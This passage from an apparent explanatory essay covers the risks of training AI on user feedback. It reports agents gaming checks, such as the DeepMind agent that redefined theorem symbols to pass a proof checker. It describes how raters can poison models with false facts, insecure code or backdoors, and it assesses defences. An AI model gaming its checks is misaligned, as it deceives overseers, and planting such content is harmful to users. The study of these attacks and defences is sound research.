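These experiments covered only programming problems with one faulty test. Software gave the verdicts, so the results don't show how agents respond to a human operator's approval or refusal. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but a cheat can spread without being planted. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that shared a library of accepted mathematical proofs. One agent found that it could pass the checker by changing what a theorem's symbols meant. The platform automatically added accepted proofs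 to the library, including the fraudulent ones. Other agents found these, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live use gives a model more ways to game its reward, but argue that real users make gaming harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, but people using a real product need working code and react badly when they don't get it, so each attempted cheat "essentially becomes a bug report."

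They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a model that earns more reward must be better. That is true by definition, but neither of Cursor's rewards met that condition. Cursor says it caught the needless questions through monitoring, and it doesn't say that users' complaints revealed either failure.

There is good evidence that simulated users are poor substitutes for people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulators objected less often than people did when something went wrong, and many gave more favourable ratings. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Simulated users also revealed different failures than people did. A developer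 who trains only on simulated users will therefore miss some problems that real customers would complain about.

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) makes the same argument as Cursor, but about a video recommender. Training on users' behaviour raised watch time by 0.610%, while training on a network's predictions of their reactions raised it by 0.537%. But watch time can also rise when videos are merely hard to stop watching, so the larger increase doesn't show that real feedback reduced gaming.

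Real users can expose an error only if they notice it. A programmer will probably see that code doesn't run, but may keep an edit with a security hole for months. Cursor's A/B tests measured how many edits stayed in the codebase, so such an edit would count as a success. A customer who is told that a flight is booked may give a thumbs-up and find out only at the airport that it wasn't.

People are especially unlikely to object when a model supports their own mistake. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined 1,777 real chatbot conversations in which the assistant had either challenged or endorsed a user's belief. After the assistant endorsed a belief that an AI judge considered wrong, 12% of users who replied objected, compared with 7% when the belief was right. A simulated user built on a GPT model objected more often, 58% of the time when the belief was wrong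 and 16% when it was right.

Huang hadn't planned this comparison in advance, and the judge belonged to the same family of models as the simulator, so the two may have treated the same answers as correct. The conversations also had no failed task to alert the user, which may be why the result differs from the comparison with 451 people, where users were trying to complete tasks.

Users may also reward a harmful result because they enjoy it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could distort someone's beliefs or values, or lead them to act against those values. Fewer than one in 1,000 conversations were severe cases. But among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received thumbs-ups at an above-average rate. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written, then later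 regretted it and felt that the words weren't their own.

Experiments suggest that people like sycophantic assistants partly because they feel understood by them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those people were more likely than the others to say that the assistant they chose had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice.

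But users don't necessarily demand flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated an ordinary assistant about as well as the sycophantic ones, although they gave a deliberately objective assistant an average of 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic one.

Cursor's argument is therefore strongest for failures that interrupt someone's work. Adding users doesn't help with errors that none of them can see, and it strengthens the wrong signal when many of them like a bad result.

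### Remedies

**Penalties for missing data.** Developers can score every attempt, including those that produce no usable result, as Cursor now does with broken calls. Filling the gaps with the average score would be a mistake, because the model could still gain by breaking calls on harder tasks. In the earlier example with 1,000 tasks, the average reward for honest attempts is 0.24. If a broken call also earned 0.24, breaking it would have a higher expected reward than an honest attempt whenever the chance of success was below 62%.

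Some results are missing for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a lost connection, so penalising every missing result adds noise. Comparing the share of missing results between versions is useful because a sudden rise suggests the new version has found a way to avoid being scored. Developers can't penalise a lack of ratings in the same way when 99.9% of replies get no heart.

A company can lower a reply's score if the reply later turns out to be false. Suppose a customer gives +1 to a false claim that a booking worked and −1 to an honest report of the error. If the company later finds a share d of the false claims and subtracts a penalty L from the score of each, a false claim scores 1 − dL on average. An honest report scores higher only if dL is greater than 2. If the company finds only a quarter of the false claims, L must be greater than 8. Rewarding honest reports of errors would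 reduce the penalty needed.

**Independent checks.** Software can compare the model's claim with the booking tool's record, so the company can catch a lie before the customer does. This check would miss an attempt to talk the customer out of booking. For code, Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests that agents can't see and so can't write special answers for. Agents also copied rejected cheats, so removing those from the shared record might help, but Vaid hasn't tested this.

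Meta compares two reward models, one trained on conversations with users and one on internal conversations. For one new version of its character chatbots, the model trained on user conversations scored it above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, but the model trained on internal conversations did so in only 43.7%. In real use, engagement fell by 2.9%. *CharacterFlywheel* now treats such a disagreement, or a win rate above 65%, as a warning. But both reward models are built to favor engaging answers, so they could agree on one that is harmful.

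Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores highly for helpfulness. If the two scores are just added, enough predicted hearts can make up for an unhelpful goodbye. They haven't tested this rule, and it would work only if the helpfulness score is harder to game than the hearts.

People can also read a random sample of real conversations. If a model manipulates 2% of users, a sample of conversations from 100 users has an 87% chance of including at least one who was manipulated, and a sample from 300 is almost certain to. The reviewers still have to recognise the manipulation, which is difficult when it looks like friendly advice.

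## How users can plant behaviour through ratings

Meta's assistant learned to say goodbye too often by accident, but a user can also deliberately try to teach a model something false or harmful. Users can do this without editing the training data, by influencing what the model says and then rating it. If the developer trains on those ratings, a statement that one user got the model to make may become more likely in its responses to everyone.

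People have manipulated public chatbots for years. Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot, in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day because users had got it to post racist and abusive messages. Some of those posts only repeated what a user had told Tay to say. Tay is evidence that people can easily control what a chatbot says, but not that ratings can change its later behaviour.

### An attack on two small models

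Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether users can plant behaviour through ratings. They used two open models with 7 billion parameters each, Zephyr and Qwen 2.5, and mainly report the results for Zephyr. Their standard training set had 2,000 rated answers, 1,800 from ordinary feedback and 200 from a simulated attacker. The attacker sent requests that led the model to include target content in some of its answers, then approved those answers and rejected the others. The targets were invented facts (such as a description of an animal that doesn't exist), false financial news, and code that connects to a website without verifying its identity.

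The researchers first tested this kind of training with an attacker who had direct access to the data and could write the examples. The trained model chose the false statement on 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of answers to open questions. These figures are an upper limit, because an ordinary user has no such access. The effects an ordinary user achieved were weaker and varied much more.

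| Target | Multiple choice | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Rose from 5% to 51% or 65%, depending on the attacker's requests | Model kept its old answers |
| False financial news | Rose from 34% to 80.7% | Model kept its old answers |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

Each multiple-choice question had two options, so a model that guessed would choose the false one half the time. The model went from nearly always rejecting the invented fact to choosing it 51% of the time, which is close to the rate for guessing. The 53% for insecure code is also close to that rate. The 60% on open coding tasks is more worrying, because a programmer would receive the insecure code without seeing a safer alternative.

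On open questions about invented facts and false news, the model gave the same answers as before, even when the attacker supplied up to 40% of 5,000 examples. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them the attacker's, the planted content appeared in 16% of answers. The attack could therefore make the model accept a falsehood it was shown, but rarely made it state one unprompted. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a tendency the model already has, such as using a common coding shortcut, is easier than replacing facts it has learned.

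Those results come from KTO, which learns from single ratings. With DPO, which learns from pairs, the figures for invented facts were only 11% on multiple choice and 5% on open questions. The paper calls the two methods' effects comparable, but from these figures DPO seems to have been much harder to influence.

### Why general tests miss it

When the attacker had direct access and the model chose the planted falsehood 97% of the time, the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. Such a test covers many subjects, so one false belief changes very few answers. Even if one question in 10,000 were about the planted claim, getting it wrong would lower the score by only 0.01 percentage points.

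Developers often look for a drop in general ability as a sign of bad training data, but here there was almost none. To find the change, they would have to ask about the subject the attacker targeted, without knowing what it is.

### From the experiment to a commercial product

Hillel and colleagues contacted major developers about the problem but could not test their safeguards. They did get GPT-5, a stronger model, to produce the attacker's statement, the first step of the attack, in 43% of attempts. They didn't train GPT-5 on the resulting ratings, so they don't know whether it would keep making the false statement after training.

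Some features of commercial training should make the attack harder. OpenAI and Meta have combined user ratings with other reward signals, and a good signal for accuracy could outweigh false approval. Companies may also train on only some of their ratings. If an attacker needs 100 false examples in the training set and the company trains on a random 1% of ratings, the attacker has to submit about 10,000 of them.

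A large product also has far more honest feedback than the experiment did. In the tests with financial news, 100 false examples were enough for a clear effect. When the researchers mixed the attacker's examples with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time, compared with 34% originally. That result may not hold with the millions of ordinary ratings a popular chatbot might collect.

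### A fixed number or a fixed share?

Extra honest feedback protects a model only if attackers need a certain share of the data rather than a fixed number of ratings. If 200 false ratings work because they are 10% of the training set, an attacker would need 100,000 in a set of 1 million. If only the number matters, 200 would still be enough in the larger set.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) give the best evidence for a fixed number in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. 250 poisoned documents were enough to make every model write gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. The pattern was similar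 when they trained an existing model further, where raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

However, these attackers wrote the bad examples themselves, which someone who can only rate answers can't do. In *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) also found the opposite pattern when they tried to make models generally fond of a person or country, with success depending on the share of bad examples. A reader commenting on their post suggested a plausible explanation, which is that ordinary examples don't contain a rare trigger, so they don't contradict a backdoor, but they do contradict a change in the model's general behaviour.

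The theoretical work discussed here doesn't establish that an attacker needs a fixed share of the data. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who adds false comparisons to impose an entire policy, not just one fact. It calculates a number of false comparisons that is always enough, and this number grows in proportion to the honest data. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) describes this as the number an attacker needs, but the 2025 proof doesn't rule out success with fewer. Nika and colleagues also give a minimum for DPO, but it falls as the honest dataset grows and eventually drops below zero, at which point it rules nothing out.

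Yang and colleagues prove a minimum of their own for an attacker who reverses existing comparisons. For a simple class of models trained with DPO,

number of reversed comparisons ≥ ‖g‖ / (2β).

Here g is the gradient of the training loss on the honest data, evaluated at the model the attacker wants. Its size, ‖g‖, measures how strongly the honest data would pull training away from that model. The setting β controls DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model. Reversing one comparison can change the gradient by at most 2β, so the attacker needs enough reversals to cancel the pull. If β is 0.1 and ‖g‖ is 40, that takes at least 200 reversals.

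Every honest comparison adds to the pull, but those about unrelated subjects add little. This may reconcile the two views. Suppose an attacker submits 200 ratings favouring the false claim that a company is bankrupt. If honest users have rated 10 answers on the subject, 95% of the ratings on it are the attacker's. If they have rated 10,000, only 2% are. The number of ratings on other subjects hardly matters. Claims about obscure subjects should therefore be much easier to plant than claims about famous ones. Hillel and colleagues give a similar explanation for their results, that most honest feedback is about something else and so can't cancel the attacker's.

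Honest data can even strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for requests that mentioned the name Michael. A second model trained only on those lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the second model answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. The contrast with the ordinary lists linked the hidden trait to the name instead of to number lists in general.

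The attack still needed a minimum number of bad examples, and it didn't involve ratings. But it shows that a developer could train a test model on a suspicious batch of feedback alone, see no harm, and still get a backdoor after adding that batch to the rest of the data.

### Raters who exaggerate

Some people distort ratings without wanting the model to say anything false. These strategic raters exaggerate a real preference to outweigh other people's, whereas malicious raters approve answers they know to be bad. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses strategic rating.

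The Bradley-Terry model, which turns choices into scores, estimates how strong a preference is from how consistent it is. If a user picks detailed answers over brief ones 82% of the time, detailed answers score about 1.5 higher. The user can exaggerate this preference by picking the detailed answer almost every time, even when they prefer the brief one.

Suppose three people use the same assistant. Amara prefers detailed answers by 1.5, while Ben and Chloe each prefer brief ones by 1.

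| | Everyone is honest | Amara picks detail 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Amara | +1.5 | +2.9 |
| Ben | −1 | −1 |
| Chloe | −1 | −1 |
| Total | −0.5, so brief answers win | +0.9, so detailed answers win |
| Median | −1, so brief answers win | −1, so brief answers win |

Amara gets what she wants by exaggerating, although the group as a whole is worse off. Using the median, the middle of the three values, prevents this but also ignores real differences in how strongly people feel. If Amara's true preference were 2.9, perhaps because brief answers leave out something she needs for her work, detailed answers would be better for the group by total score, but using the median would still result in brief ones.

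Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that this conflict is general. When a method adds up raters' preferences, a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. A method that gives raters no reason to exaggerate can produce a result k times worse than the best possible one, where k is the number of raters. The proof uses a voting theorem which implies that such a method must either always follow the same rater or always choose between the same two options.

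They also propose a version of the median rule that gives raters little to gain from exaggerating and approaches the best result as the number of raters and ratings grows. It assumes that developers can adjust each quality people care about independently, for example by making answers longer without changing their tone, which may not be possible with real models.

### Limits on each account

A simple defence is to limit how much one account can influence an update. If each account counts for at most five ratings, an attacker who needs 200 ratings must control 40 accounts. But the limit also reduces the influence of an expert who has carefully rated 100 answers.

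Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by visitors' votes, has faced a similar problem. Visitors see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. In simulations for *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), an attacker who could recognise the models' writing needed 322 votes to move one model from fifth place to fourth and 3,127 to move it to first. Reaching first place took about 206,000 queries, because the site picks models at random and the target seldom appeared. Logins, limits on the rate of voting and tests for bots make such attacks more expensive. The site's operators knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking.

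Such barriers don't stop a determined attacker, though. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) describes sending automated queries to the live site and getting past both of its bot checks. The paper suggests also looking for accounts whose behaviour is unusual over many sessions.

A developer who identifies such accounts can discard all their feedback. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022) tested how much this could help by training software to recognise unsafe messages using labels from people, half of whom were trolls. The software misclassified 31% of messages when trained on all the labels and 8% when the trolls' labels were removed. With a set of honest labels as large as the original set, the error rate was 4%, so having less data still made the software less accurate, even when the developer knew exactly whom to exclude.

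### Discarding feedback on dictated answers

In the attack by Hillel and colleagues, the requests contained the answer the attacker wanted. A developer could compare each rated answer with the request and discard the rating if the answer mainly repeats what the user supplied. The developer wouldn't need to know whether the repeated statement was false.

But people have many honest reasons to supply the text of an answer, such as asking for proofreading, practising dialogues or wanting certain sentences in a letter. If 5% of honest ratings concern such requests, the developer loses those ratings, and the model may improve more slowly at these tasks. An attacker could also look for less obvious ways to steer an answer, but the filter would at least stop the simplest version of the attack, which needs no technical skill.

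Filters that look for suspicious content are less dependable. Draganov and colleagues gave an AI reviewer a full description of their attack, including the person or country it was meant to promote. The reviewer checked every example three times, and they removed any it flagged even once, but the attack still worked. Removing every visible mention of a subject may therefore not be enough. However, their bad examples came from a model with hidden instructions, not from user ratings, so filtering ratings might still work.

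### Training that tolerates false ratings

Developers can also change the training loss to allow for errors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains a version for DPO, which assumes that every comparison has the same chance ε of recording the wrong winner:

L_robust = [ (1 − ε) × L(recorded order) − ε × L(reverse order) ] / (1 − 2ε)

L is the ordinary DPO loss. If the error rate ε is 10%, the recorded order gets a weight of 1.125 and the reverse order gets −0.125. The errors cancel over many comparisons, because the true order has an average weight of 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1 and the false order has an average weight of 0.1 × 1.125 − 0.9 × 0.125 = 0. At an error rate of 50%, the ratings are pure noise and the formula divides by zero.

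An attacker concentrates false ratings on one subject. If 200 of 1 million comparisons are false, the overall error rate is 0.02%, and correcting for that rate changes almost nothing. But 95% of the ratings on the question of the bankrupt company could still be false. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports a method that handles errors better than earlier methods, but the tests used random errors and a general bias towards short answers, not an attack on one subject.

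Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, designed a defence against deliberate attacks. They calculate how much reversing each comparison would change the training, then remove the most influential comparisons or give them less weight, without trying to identify the false ones. In their main tests, an attacker reversed 48,000 of 160,000 comparisons. They used KL divergence, where 0 means no difference, to measure how far the resulting model was from one trained on honest data.

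| Attack | Without the defence | Comparisons removed | Comparisons given less weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses the most influential comparisons | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
| Aims for a chosen target model | 0.130 | 0.118 | 0.123 |

The first attack is the most favourable test possible, because the defender guessed the attack's size correctly and so removed the same comparisons that the attacker had reversed. Against the second attack, the defence reduced the distance by only 9% or 5%. (All three figures for that attack include a penalty that keeps the model near its starting point.)

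Removing influential comparisons also discards honest ones, which may be the most useful for training. The developer has to guess how many ratings are false, and the guarantee doesn't hold if the guess is too low. Guessing too high wastes good data. Against small attacks, the defence sometimes did more harm than the attack would have. The tests mainly used models much simpler than a chatbot. *PORT* (2026) adds that some robust methods discard a whole pair of answers when only a few words in it are misleading.

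For a model that keeps updating, errors can also build up from one version to the next. Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, prepare for the worst case in which the measured chance that people prefer one answer to another is wrong by up to ρ. They prove that training for this case is the same as minimising

usual loss + ρβ × average of |h|,

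where h measures how far the model's relative preference between two answers has moved from the reference model's. The extra term discourages strong new preferences, including correct ones. It also covers only errors up to ρ. If 5% of honest people would prefer the answer that calls the company bankrupt, but 95% of ratings do, the error is 0.9, far beyond what a small ρ allows for.

### Checking for changed facts

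Developers could catch some false claims after training by asking the old and new versions of a model the same factual questions many times. A rise from 5% to 51% in support for an invented fact would be obvious. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) recommends a similar check for web pages, comparing copies from different dates and treating newly added user comments as riskier.

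Choosing the questions is difficult. A fixed list will probably omit an obscure company, so it would be better to draw questions from the claims that recent ratings have rewarded. Even then, a changed answer could reflect either a planted falsehood or real news, so someone has to look up each one. That takes time, which is a problem if a new version comes out every five hours. A staged release would limit how many people see a false answer in the meantime, and a rollback could remove it. The check could also miss a backdoor if the questions don't contain its trigger.

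### Keeping feedback personal

If an assistant stores feedback only in each user's own memory, a user who falsely teaches it that a company is bankrupt misleads only themselves. Users also gain nothing by exaggerating their preferences, because those preferences affect only their own answers.

The drawback is that useful lessons, such as a programmer's warning about insecure code, don't spread either. Developers could check each correction independently before letting it into the shared model, which works for code they can test but is slow for claims that someone has to research. A memory that all users share has no such protection, since a false note there can reach other people without any training.
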